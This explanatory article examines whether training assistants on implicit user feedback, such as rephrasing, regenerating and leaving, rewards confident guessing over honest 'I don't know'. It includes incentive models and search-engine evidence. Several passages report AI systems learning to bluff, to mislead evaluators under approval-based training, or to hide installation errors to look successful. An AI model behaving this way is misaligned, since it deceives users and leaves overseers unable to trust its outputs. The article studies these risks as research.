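# Whether training on users' implicit feedback teaches AI assistants to stop hedging

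## How user behaviour becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that companies train in two broad stages, first to predict text and then on judgements of which responses are good. For the second stage, companies have mostly paid annotators to compare responses. Since at least 2023, some have also used what users do after a response, such as asking again, requesting another answer or leaving. This data costs little and reflects real use, but training on it may penalise honesty, because users can react to an assistant that admits ignorance in the same way as to one that has failed.

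In an invented example, a user asks who designed the bandstand in a small town's park. The assistant says it doesn't know and suggests the county archive. The user tries again with "Name the architect of the bandstand, built around 1890." This time the assistant confidently gives a name, and the user closes the window. The name is made up, but the user never finds out. The log shows that the user asked again after the assistant admitted ignorance and stopped after it gave a confident answer, so someone skimming it would think the first response was bad and the second was good.

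### The terms

Everything the user did there is potential *implicit feedback*, which is behaviour that somebody later treats as a judgement of a response, although nobody asked the user for one. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement the user chooses to give, such as a thumbs-down, a star rating or a heart reaction. The second question was a *reformulation*, a new message or search query that rewords the previous request. The user could instead have pressed the button for *regeneration*, which asks the assistant for another response to the same message. Closing the window was *abandonment*, ending a search or conversation without a further click or message. Abandonment is hard to interpret because people also leave when they have what they came for. For example, someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may see the forecast at the top of the results and leave, which search researchers call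 *good abandonment*.

The assistant's first reply was an *honest abstention*, meaning that it declined to answer because it did not know. Declining to give the date of the next large earthquake is also honest abstention, because nobody knows it. *Hedging* means giving an answer but marking it as uncertain, as in "possibly the borough surveyor, but I'm not sure". In a *safety refusal*, the assistant declines because the request looks harmful, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's email. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found in chat logs that users object to safety refusals, including correct ones. But users may react differently when the assistant declines because it doesn't know the answer. Most of the direct evidence concerns refusals, so it is weaker evidence about honest abstention and weaker still about hedging.

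Researchers use "implicit" and "explicit" loosely. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes heart reactions in Meta's chatbot as implicit signals, though a user has to press and hold a response and then pick the heart. By the definitions above, a heart is explicit feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classes ratings as explicit and clicks, copies and skips as implicit, yet counts "liking" among the implicit signals.

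A typed remark such as "that's wrong" is a borderline case between explicit and implicit feedback. It makes most sense to treat it as implicit, because the company never asked for a judgment and someone has to infer one from the text.

### From a log to labelled data

The training signal is derived from the text of conversations and any button presses the interface stores. Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbot characters, recorded how many messages the user sent after each response, whether the user regenerated it and any star rating. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) used 50 million records of this kind. Academic researchers mostly rely on two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site that people visit to compare models, while WildChat's operators gave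 users free access to GPT models in return for the logs. People who are testing a model may well react differently to "I don't know" than people who need an answer.

The next step is labelling, which uses the user's behaviour to judge the response before it. Early systems used simple rules. Irvine and colleagues tried several. One marked the last response or responses before a user stopped as bad and all earlier ones as good, and another marked every regenerated response as bad. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) included a similar rule in their work on Meta's BlenderBot, which counted a response as good if the user replied to it at all and bad if the user quit. They called such signals coarse proxies.

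In the bandstand exchange, the quitting rule favours the honest abstention, the opposite of the feared result. The abstention counts as good because the user replied to it, and the answer naming a fictitious architect counts as bad because the conversation ended there. Under the regeneration rule, the abstention would count as bad if the user had pressed the button. So whether implicit feedback penalises an honest "I don't know" depends partly on which behaviour a company chooses to count before any training. Both systems were social chatbots whose makers wanted long conversations, but for an assistant that answers questions, a user leaving may be a sign of success.

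Newer pipelines give the user's follow-up message to a language model and ask what it implies about the response. A technical disclosure by Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025), *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, has just two classes: a "refinement", in which the user tries to repair a failed response (negative), and a "follow-up", which signals that the response met the user's goal (positive). Other researchers have taken up a finer scheme from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. It has five categories, here with the number of cases that one of them found by hand in 223 conversations:

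- Repeating or rephrasing the request (37).
- Pointing out an error and supplying a correction, as in "No, I wanted..." (18).
- Pointing out an error without a correction, as in "That's incorrect" (13).
- Asking for clarification, as in "Was it like that?" (24).
- Praise or thanks (9).

All but the last category count as negative, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues regard a request for clarification as a milder complaint because the response was heading in the right direction. The most common category is rephrasing, which is what the bandstand user did. The scheme records that a user asked again, but it has no category for cases where the earlier response was as good as an honest assistant could have given.

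Papers define the categories differently. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat. Excluding opening requests, about 55 percent were new requests, 36 percent were further attempts that included some feedback, 7 percent repeated the same prompt without adding anything, and under 2 percent were praise. In this scheme a substantial reformulation counts as a new request, so a message that Don-Yehiya and colleagues would classify as negative feedback may not be counted as feedback at all.

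The labels are also rough. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 101 passages of feedback by hand, then prompted an open model, Mixtral, to find the same feedback. It flagged 134 passages, 58 of which matched theirs. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same categories with a new prompt and GPT-4o-mini. On conversations in which they had labelled every user turn, the model found 36 percent of the feedback, and 61 percent of what it flagged was right.

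Both comparisons use other people's reading of the message as the standard. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the users' own reports of dissatisfaction, on 824 messages to ChatGPT. With the user's message alone, its best detector scored 33 percent on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall, where random guessing scores 17.8. The sample is small and covers dissatisfaction of every kind, with no separate figure for refusals or hedges. When GPT-5.1 also saw the preceding response, one of its errors was to mistake a harmless change of subject for dissatisfaction. A user who accepts "I don't know" and moves on could be misread in the same way. Random labelling mistakes mostly dilute the signal, but mistakes that fall more often on honest abstentions would push training against abstaining.

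*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives the clearest example of what a company can do about unfair user verdicts. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, had a Qwen model label each round in logs of senior software engineers working with a coding assistant. Restating a requirement in different words counts as an implicit rejection. The model is instructed to label a round negative whenever the user is dissatisfied, even if it judges the assistant to be right, and to record in a separate field whether the user's evaluation was fair. Ambiguous messages default to neutral. Excluding opening messages, 76.6 percent of rounds were labelled neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive.

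If an engineer rejects an honest "I can't tell from this log what caused the crash", the round should get a negative label and a note that the rejection was unreasonable. That note would help protect honest abstention, but the training losses in the paper use the positive, neutral or negative label and have no term for whether the rejection was fair.

### From labels to an updated assistant

Developers can use the labels to train a *reward model*, which predicts how good a response is. Its scores then guide the assistant's training. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million responses from Meta's chatbot, each marked 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 if not. A 0 does not mean that the user disliked the response. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they raised the share with hearts to 10 percent in the training data.

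Wang and colleagues make the ambiguity precise. For a signal such as copying, they write

$$Y = Y^{*} \cdot T$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the user copied the response, $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user liked it, and $T$ is 1 if the user is acting on their opinion at all. A zero can come from dislike or from inaction. The chance that $T$ is 1 varies with the kind of response, and statisticians call a chance of this sort a *propensity*: the probability that a user sees an item or acts on it, whatever its quality. People copy factual answers into documents and rarely copy small talk. Presumably almost nobody copies "I don't know" either, even when it has saved them from a wrong answer.

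Developers can use a reward model without changing the assistant. Irvine and colleagues generated several candidate responses with their chatbot and showed the user the one with the highest score. Pang and colleagues did the same with twenty candidates. Developers can also use the reward model for reinforcement learning, which has a more permanent effect because it adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

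Another method builds *preference pairs*, each with a preferred and a rejected response, instead of giving each response an absolute score. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a rephrased request provides such a pair with little extra work, if one assumes that the response after the rephrasing is better. In the bandstand exchange, that assumption makes the answer naming a fictitious architect the preferred response and "I don't know" the rejected one. They only suggest this idea. In their own preference training, the negative examples were responses after which the user had pointed out an error, because they thought this signal was probably the strongest. A plain rephrasing would therefore not have counted against the assistant.

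Jin and colleagues took a less direct route: a model rewrites the original response in the light of the user's follow-up, and the rewrite becomes the preferred half of the pair. They threw out rewrites that a reward model scored below the original. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, add a step in which the model first condenses the complaint into rules for a better response. They also note a gap in all such data, which is that many users simply exit. With pairs in hand, Jin and colleagues used direct preference optimisation. Leaving out a term for each user's known tastes, training raises the average of

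$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y^{+}$ the preferred and $y^{-}$ the rejected response, $\pi$ the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the model separates the two responses. The expression grows when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It has no term for whether a response is true, so if the pairs favour guesses over abstentions, the training does too.

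Training is even possible without labels. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) computes the probability of each word in the original response, then recomputes it with the user's follow-up included. In the paper's example, a user demands YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. If the complaint makes a word more or less probable, training moves that word's probability in the same direction. A follow-up that insists on an architect's name could plausibly lower the probability of "I don't know" in the same way, though the paper's example concerns a broken instruction, not abstention.

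Finally, the company releases the updated assistant, users react to it, and the cycle can start again. If the update has made abstentions rarer, the next log contains fewer of them to learn from.

### The claim as a chain

The worry that this process teaches assistants to stop admitting uncertainty combines four claims, and it needs all of them:

1. Honest uncertainty, whether a hedge or an abstention, draws more negative-looking behaviour than a confident answer to the same question would have drawn.
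2. The labeller, human or machine, reads that behaviour as dissatisfaction with the response.
3. Training on the resulting labels makes such responses rarer.
4. No other signal in the assistant's training restores them.

For the claim about behaviour, the right comparison is often between an abstention and a wrong guess. Users who notice a wrong guess may complain about it more bitterly than about an abstention. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the *detection rate*, the share of wrong answers that users notice soon enough for their behaviour to show it. In the bandstand exchange, the user did not notice that the answer was wrong.

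Companies seldom train on user behaviour alone. Han and colleagues, for example, combined their heart-based reward with one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety reward partly protects safety refusals. None of the three rewards was built specifically for honest abstention, so any protection for it would have to come indirectly, from annotators who happened to prefer an honest "I don't know" to a bluff.

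Different kinds of evidence cover different steps between user behaviour and a trained model. Search and voice-assistant logs provide evidence about how users behave, as do experiments that show people refusals or hedged answers. Chat logs provide evidence about both behaviour and labelling, because researchers working at that scale usually see the behaviour through a labeller's categories. Training experiments can show whether a given set of labels makes a response rarer, and company reports can show whether the effect persists alongside the other signals in a live product. The statistical corrections developed for search clicks apply to the labelling step, where researchers use them to try to separate the quality of a result from everything else that makes people click.

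## When a feedback signal makes guessing pay better than admitting ignorance

Suppose training scores an assistant only by how users react, and the assistant is unsure of an answer. If it guesses, it may be right, and the user may not notice if it is wrong. If it says it doesn't know, the user always sees that there is no answer. Which response scores better depends on rates such as how often the assistant's guesses are right and how often users notice the wrong ones.

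### The condition

Let $c$ be the probability that a plain answer, one without a hedge, is correct, and let $d$ be the detection rate. Even good answers draw some negative behaviour, at a rate $r_0$. A wrong answer looks like a good one if the user doesn't notice the error, so it also draws negative behaviour at the rate $r_0$. If the user does notice, the rate rises to $r_1$. The rate for an abstention is $q$.

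A plain answer is both wrong and noticed with probability $(1-c)d$, so on average it draws negative behaviour at the rate

$$N = r_0 + (1-c)\,d\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Abstaining scores better only if $q < N$. In terms of the assistant's chance of being right, that means

$$c < 1 - \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{q-r_0}{r_1-r_0}$$

The last fraction compares the extra negative behaviour after an abstention with that after a noticed mistake. If $d$ is smaller than that fraction, no value of $c$ meets the condition, and the assistant scores better by guessing even when certain to be wrong. The comparison is between two responses to the same question, but in real logs assistants probably abstain more on hard questions, which makes $q$ difficult to estimate.

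Suppose users either ask again, which counts against the response, or leave, which counts in its favour. In this invented example, 10 percent ask again after a good answer ($r_0 = 0.10$), 80 percent after a mistake they notice ($r_1 = 0.80$), and 50 percent after an abstention ($q = 0.50$). The fraction $(q - r_0)/(r_1 - r_0)$ is then 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57, so abstaining can score better than answering only if users notice more than 57 percent of wrong answers. If they notice 30 percent, an answer with no chance of being right leads only 31 percent of users to ask again, compared with 50 percent for "I don't know". If they notice 90 percent, abstaining scores better when the chance of being right is below about 37 percent.

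If a wrong answer harms the user as much as a right one helps, and an abstention does neither, the user would want an answer only when $c$ is above 0.5. At a detection rate of 0.9, training still teaches the assistant to guess when its chance of being right is between 37 and 50 percent, even though the user would prefer an abstention. For the two thresholds to match, the share of users who ask again after an abstention would have to fall to 41.5 percent. At a detection rate of 0.3, it would have to fall to 20.5 percent.

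The example can also be put on the scale of an exam, with +1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. The score of a wrong answer then depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Abstaining scores better if the chance of being right is below | Average score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | never | +0.48 |
| 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | −0.58 |
| 1.00 | 0.43 | −0.75 |

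When users notice only 30 percent of mistakes, a wrong answer gets almost half the credit of a right one. Even when they notice every mistake, the penalty is smaller than the −1 penalty that matches the user's interests, because people in this example dislike abstentions so much.

### How often users notice

Surveys give some idea of which mistakes people catch, but they can't measure the detection rate directly because people can't count the mistakes they missed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 percent of participants said they had come across made-up content from a language model, 18 percent said they hadn't, and 14 percent weren't sure. Of those who had, 58 percent said they recognized it by its poor quality. Many of them would probably miss an invented architect in a fluent answer.

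Whether users detect a mistake also depends on what they already know. Most people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Some interviewees checked answers in a search engine, which may reveal a mistake without leaving a trace in the chat log. The detection rate therefore probably varies a lot by topic. A programmer whose code crashes may complain within a minute, while someone who asked about a bandstand may never learn that the answer was wrong. An assistant trained on both kinds of conversation could learn to admit uncertainty about code but bluff about local history.

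Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured something close to a detection rate before and after training. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a two-choice question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. The training rewarded models for answers that people would probably approve. The figures below are the shares of wrong outputs that evaluators did not accept as correct:

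| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built from judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, reward model built from general chat preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

In two of the three rows, detection starts above the 57 percent needed for abstaining to score better than guessing in the invented example, and in all three it ends below that. So even if abstaining scores better at the start, training on approval can lower detection until guessing does. The models barely became more accurate, and the evaluators spent about as long as before on questions and slightly longer on programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

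These rates may not carry over to ordinary users. The evaluators knew their job was to find mistakes and earned more for judging correctly. Most users have less reason to check, although they have more time and sometimes learn of a mistake by acting on it. On the two-choice questions, someone flipping a coin would also have rejected half the wrong answers. The models always gave an answer, so the study provides evidence about $d$ but not about how people react to refusals or hedges.

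There is also a theoretical reason to expect problems when people judge behaviour they can only partly see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software and can hide the error message from a failed installation. If the user takes a clean log as a good sign, training on the user's preferences teaches the assistant to hide errors. The researchers prove that when such training fails to produce the best behaviour, it leads people to overestimate the results more than the best behaviour would, makes the assistant sacrifice real performance to look good, or both. An unnoticed wrong answer fits this pattern, since it gets the same reaction as a right one. The problem would disappear if users knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, since they would discount its confident answers by the right amount,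 but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### How the choice of labels changes the result

The example counts leaving as success, so a user who gives up after "I don't know" counts as satisfied. This makes abstaining look better than it should. If three quarters of users give up and only a quarter ask again, $q$ falls to 0.25. Abstaining would then score better than guessing even at a detection rate of 0.3, as long as the chance of being right was below 0.29, but only because the company had counted frustrated users as satisfied.

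If leaving counts as failure, as it did in the quitting rules for social chatbots, every comparison reverses. With the original numbers, 90 percent of users leave after a good answer and 50 percent after an abstention, so "I don't know" scores higher than an answer that is certain to be right. A mistake that the user notices would score highest, since only 20 percent leave after one. This rule would protect abstention, but no company should want it for an assistant that answers questions.

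A company might instead drop abstentions from the training data so that they aren't penalized for unfair user reactions. This removes the direct penalty but may still encourage guessing, though less strongly. If the company then trains the assistant to imitate the well-received responses that remain, every example will contain an answer. If it uses the remaining data to train a reward model, that model will have to score abstentions without having been trained on any.

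Another option is to give every abstention a fixed score, whatever the user does next, much as the code editor Cursor sets a reward for showing no suggestion. The effect of setting that score to zero depends on the rest of the scale. If a satisfied user scores 1 and a dissatisfied one 0, abstaining ties with the worst outcome, so guessing scores higher on average whenever any users would be satisfied with a guess. If a satisfied user scores 0 and a dissatisfied one −1, zero is the best possible score, and the assistant should abstain on everything because even good answers draw a few complaints. If the scores are +1 and −1, abstaining scores higher on average when more than half of users would be dissatisfied with the answer.

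### What a regeneration teaches

Regenerating a response can produce the same kind of preference pair as rephrasing a request. Language models generate text partly at random, so a user who regenerates "I don't know" may get an architect's name on the second attempt. A developer who assumes that people regenerate bad responses and stop at good ones will rank the name above "I don't know", even though the model had no more information about the bandstand the second time.

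Users can also regenerate a guess and get an abstention. Suppose that each response is an independent draw and that the developer always prefers the later one. The assistant is then equally likely to produce the two responses in either order, so the balance depends only on how often users regenerate after each kind. If we treat $q$ as the rate after an abstention and $N$ as the rate after a guess, the guess wins a share $q/(q+N)$ of the mixed pairs. For a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right, this share is 63 percent at a detection rate of 0.3 and 43 percent at a rate of 0.9.

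The usual way to turn pairs into rewards, which Lang and colleagues also use, assumes that people prefer one response to another with probability $\sigma(\beta(G - G'))$. Here $G$ and $G'$ are the values of the two responses, $\beta$ sets how consistently people choose the better one, and $\sigma$ is the function from the preference formula in the previous section. Fitting this to the mixed pairs gives

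$$G_{\text{guess}} - G_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{N}$$

The guess gets the higher value exactly when $q$ is greater than $N$, so regeneration pairs give the same condition as before. The pairs can be more lopsided in practice if a developer discards every pair whose preferred response is an abstention, perhaps because abstentions look like failed generations. All the remaining mixed pairs then favour guessing, so no finite difference in value fits the data perfectly, and training keeps widening the gap until something else limits it.

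Some pipelines generate new responses instead of using the logged ones. In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 summarises what a user seems to want, such as "concise and direct answers", and a model follows that summary to generate the preferred response in a pair. If GPT-4 inferred that preference from a complaint about the assistant admitting it didn't know, the new response might well be a guess. The researchers guarded against harmful preferences, such as a wish for explicit content, but a wish for a straight answer is not harmful in that sense.

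### Why hedged answers differ

A hedged answer such as "Possibly the borough surveyor, but I'm not sure" may still be right, and if it is, the user has what they came for. The rate $q$ therefore doesn't apply to hedged answers, which have their own rates. Users might be slightly annoyed by a hedge when the answer is good and somewhat more forgiving when it is bad.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 15 percent of users ask again after a hedged answer that is right or whose error they miss, and 55 percent after one they notice is wrong. For plain answers the figures are still 10 and 80 percent. At a detection rate of 0.3, where abstaining never scores better than answering, hedging scores better than a plain answer whenever the chance of being right is below 0.44. At a detection rate of 0.9, that threshold rises to 0.81. A signal that eliminates abstention could therefore still leave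 plenty of hedging.

But a useful hedge also prompts people to check. If it raises the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.6, users catch mistakes they would otherwise have missed, and the hedged answer scores lower than the plain one at every level of confidence. A hedge that users ignore would therefore score better than one that prompts them to check. Experiments would need to test whether real hedges have either effect, because results about refusals can't settle it.

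### The comparison with exams

The best-known argument that language models learn to guess is about test scoring rather than user feedback. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a grader that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess can't score worse than "I don't know" and might score better, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing errors.

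Scores for two OpenAI models in the company's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) show the effect. On a set of factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly, got 75 percent wrong and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly, got 26 percent wrong and abstained on 52 percent. o4-mini has the higher accuracy score even though it made almost three times as many errors.

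Users might not reach the same verdict. With the invented reaction rates from earlier and a detection rate of 0.3, about 26 percent of users would ask again after o4-mini's responses and 36 percent after gpt-5-thinking-mini's. At a detection rate of 0.9, the figures are 58 and 47 percent, so gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, does better. The two percentages are equal at a detection rate of about 0.59.

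Unlike an answer key, which catches every wrong answer and gives it the same zero as an abstention, users catch only some wrong answers. Their feedback can therefore favor admitting ignorance more than an exam does, or much less. In the example, a wrong answer and an abstention score the same on average at a detection rate of 0.57. Below that rate, a wrong answer scores higher, which can't happen under right-or-wrong grading. User feedback can also enter training directly, whereas benchmarks mostly shape models by influencing which ones developers choose to build and release.

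Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses $L$ points and an abstention scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. Their result covers abstention. In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they leave wordings such as "I would guess..." to future evaluations.

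Training with a penalty of this kind does change a model's behaviour. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model on logic puzzles with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 percent of puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2 percent, and the model abstained on 5 to 10 percent of easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut another model's wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34 percent.

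Telling a model about the penalty after it has been trained works less reliably. Mohamadi and colleagues warned eleven leading models of penalties as high as 100 points, but the models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they still guessed so often that they would have scored better by abstaining on every question. If user feedback has trained an assistant to guess, instructing it to be careful may not undo that training.

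Penalizing wrong answers in training requires knowing which answers are wrong. A puzzle answer can be checked against the solution, but a chat log mostly shows the mistakes that users noticed. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, because inventing someone's birthday in ordinary life soon leads to embarrassment. Users could teach an assistant the same lesson if they discover the mistake and come back to complain. But if a user puts the name of an architect the assistant invented on a plaque and learns of the error a year later, the user will be embarrassed and the training data will still show a satisfied user.

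## Reformulation and abandonment in search engines and voice assistants

Long before chat assistants existed, search companies had trouble distinguishing satisfied users from those who had given up, because both can leave the same log. At first, the companies mostly treated a click on a result as approval and a search without a click as failure. Clicks were a poor guide, partly because people tend to click on whatever is at the top of the page, a bias that researchers later tried to correct with click models. Researchers therefore also studied whether users searched again and what it meant when they left without clicking.

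None of the search studies reports separately on honest abstention or hedging. Search engines can't express doubt in a list of links, and the closest equivalent to "I don't know" is a page with no useful results. Voice assistants do tell users that they don't know, so Amazon's research on Alexa is more directly relevant.

### Asking again

Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond Clicks*, took pairs of consecutive queries that people had typed into a commercial search engine during one week in 2011. At least three judges reviewed each pair, looking at the result pages and clicks, and decided whether the first query had met the user's need. That left about 6,000 pairs for testing different ways of predicting the judges' verdict:

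| Information used | Verdicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Whether the user clicked on a result | 38.9% |
| Whether a click led to at least 50 seconds on a page | 60.6% |
| Whether the next query was a reformulation | 79.2% |
| Reformulation and clicks together | 84.2% |

The published figures imply that roughly 60 percent of the first queries in this sample failed. Labeling every query a failure would therefore have been more accurate than treating clicks as a sign of success, and about as accurate as treating long clicks that way.

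Reformulation was much better at identifying failure than success. The judges agreed with 98 percent of the reformulation model's failure labels but only 65 percent of its success labels, because many dissatisfied users had moved on to something else. The test also left out people who never typed another query, and a third of all queries in the search logs were not followed by another.

The 98 percent figure is partly circular. Hassan and colleagues defined a reformulation as a query that modifies the previous one in the hope of better results, and the judges could see the next query when they decided whether the first had succeeded. A judge who recognised a reformulation had therefore already partly decided that the user was unhappy.

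For everyday use they suggested a simpler rule that counts a search as unsatisfying if a similar query follows within five minutes. They also gave an example where it fails. Someone looking up the heights of several celebrities starts each query with "how tall is", reads the answer on the results page and never clicks. The user is satisfied every time, but the rule counts every search except the last as a failure.

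Hassan and colleagues counted a user as satisfied if the search gave them evidence that what they wanted doesn't exist. By that standard, telling someone that nobody knows the date of the next large earthquake can be a success. Under the five-minute rule, it would still count as a failure if the user reworded the question to make sure.

Asking again is also a weak predictor of whether the whole search succeeds. In a separate set of labelled search tasks, people succeeded in 90 percent of those with one query and 71 percent of those with five. If a user asks a better question after "I don't know" and finds the answer, the label for the whole conversation could be positive even though the label for the first response would be negative.

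Follow-up messages in conversational search contain more detail than keyword queries. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to classify 2,061 follow-ups from Naver's conversational search engine, while trained evaluators rated the responses. Users were more likely to restate what they wanted, or to exclude or swap a condition, after a poor response. But the researchers had first removed exchanges in which the engine completely failed to meet the user's need, which may have included most abstentions. The evaluators also scored responses from 0 to 2 for how informative they were and from 0 to 1 for factual correctness. If those scores were simply added up, an uninformative "I don't know" could lose more points than a detailed wrong answer.

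### Leaving without a click

Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) introduced the idea of good abandonment in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. They sampled 3,600 Google queries from the United States, Japan and China after which the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They then judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need without a click. An exchange rate could appear on the page, for example, but a free ringtone could not.

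| Country | Phone queries a results page could have answered | Computer queries a results page could have answered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits, because Li and colleagues judged the queries alone. When they looked at the pages Google had shown, they found that about 70 percent of the answerable phone queries and 56 percent of the answerable computer queries had clearly or possibly received an answer. They couldn't ask the users, so they could tell only that an answer was probably there, not whether anybody read it or whether it was right.

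*Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva, 2020), a smaller study, did ask users. It covered 107 abandoned searches from an experiment in which people looked up facts such as Brad Pitt's age. An abandonment counted as good if the user had noticed the information box on the page and rated it useful. By that measure 77 were good and 30 bad, so the old assumption that leaving means failure would have been wrong 72 percent of the time. The share of good abandonments would probably be lower for ordinary searches, because these questions were easy and the box often contained the answer.

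In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) tried to separate good from bad abandonment on phones. Like some other researchers, they counted a query as abandoned whenever it got no click, even if the user then asked again. Sixty people did five small tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding a recent sports score, and rated their satisfaction after each one. About a third of the 461 usable abandoned queries were labelled satisfied.

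The simplest rule treated an abandoned query as a success unless the user reformulated it. It was right 61 percent of the time, while treating every abandoned query as a failure was right 68 percent of the time. A model that combined query information with swipes and reading times reached 75 percent. On a larger set of phone searches judged by crowd workers, the combined model reached 68 percent and the simple rule reached 53 percent.

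The model's most useful signals came from what people looked at. Time spent with an answer on screen correlated with satisfaction, while swiping and time spent on ordinary search results correlated with dissatisfaction. An honest abstention is usually short and contains no answer to read, so a model trained on these signals might well classify it as a failure.

When one of the sixty participants was satisfied with a task overall, Williams and colleagues labelled the last query as satisfying and every earlier one as unsatisfying. A first response that honestly said the question was unclear, and so led the user to ask a better one, would therefore have received a negative label.

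They also distinguished between signals that come from the user and signals the system controls. If the presence of a weather forecast predicts satisfaction, a search engine that optimises for predicted satisfaction may learn to show forecasts everywhere. They mostly left such features out of their model for this reason, even though adding them raised accuracy from 75 to 78 percent. The system also controls whether a response contains the words "I don't know". If a satisfaction model learns that those words predict dissatisfaction, an assistant can raise its score by dropping them, without giving better answers.

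### Search pages with written answers

Language models now write answers directly on results pages, which gives people fewer reasons to click. A team at Microsoft and Simplex AI designed a measure called Session Success Rate for testing changes to such pages. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, had trained judges review whole search sessions, including video recordings, with at least two judgements for each item. The sample contained 6,904 queries:

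| | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| User clicked on a result | 4,684 (93.5%) | 325 (6.5%) |
| User did not click | 1,008 (53.2%) | 887 (46.8%) |

So a click was a fairly good sign of success, while a query without a click was almost as likely to have failed as succeeded. These percentages don't apply to searches in general, because the researchers oversampled difficult sessions, especially those on phones and those with several queries.

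The team compared rules by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a rule identifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.50. An older rule for interpreting abandonment scored 0.45, and the new one scored 0.68. The new rule counts an abandonment as a success if the user spent some time on the results page, didn't scroll straight down or search far through it, and didn't then reformulate the query in a way that suggested a struggle. Averaged across successes and failures, it is still wrong nearly a third of the time.

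Hwang and colleagues also compared Session Success Rate with how often users returned to the search engine. In twelve randomised experiments in which return visits had clearly changed, Session Success Rate moved in the same direction in seven, showed no clear change in four and moved in the opposite direction in one. Across about 4,000 other experiments, it showed a statistically significant change 2.5 times as often as return visits did. Microsoft can therefore test changes with fewer users, but any systematic error in the measure would also influence more decisions about what to release.

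The judges inferred success from what they could see in a session and didn't survey the users. If a user read a false answer, believed it and left, the judges would probably have counted the session as a success unless they noticed the mistake.

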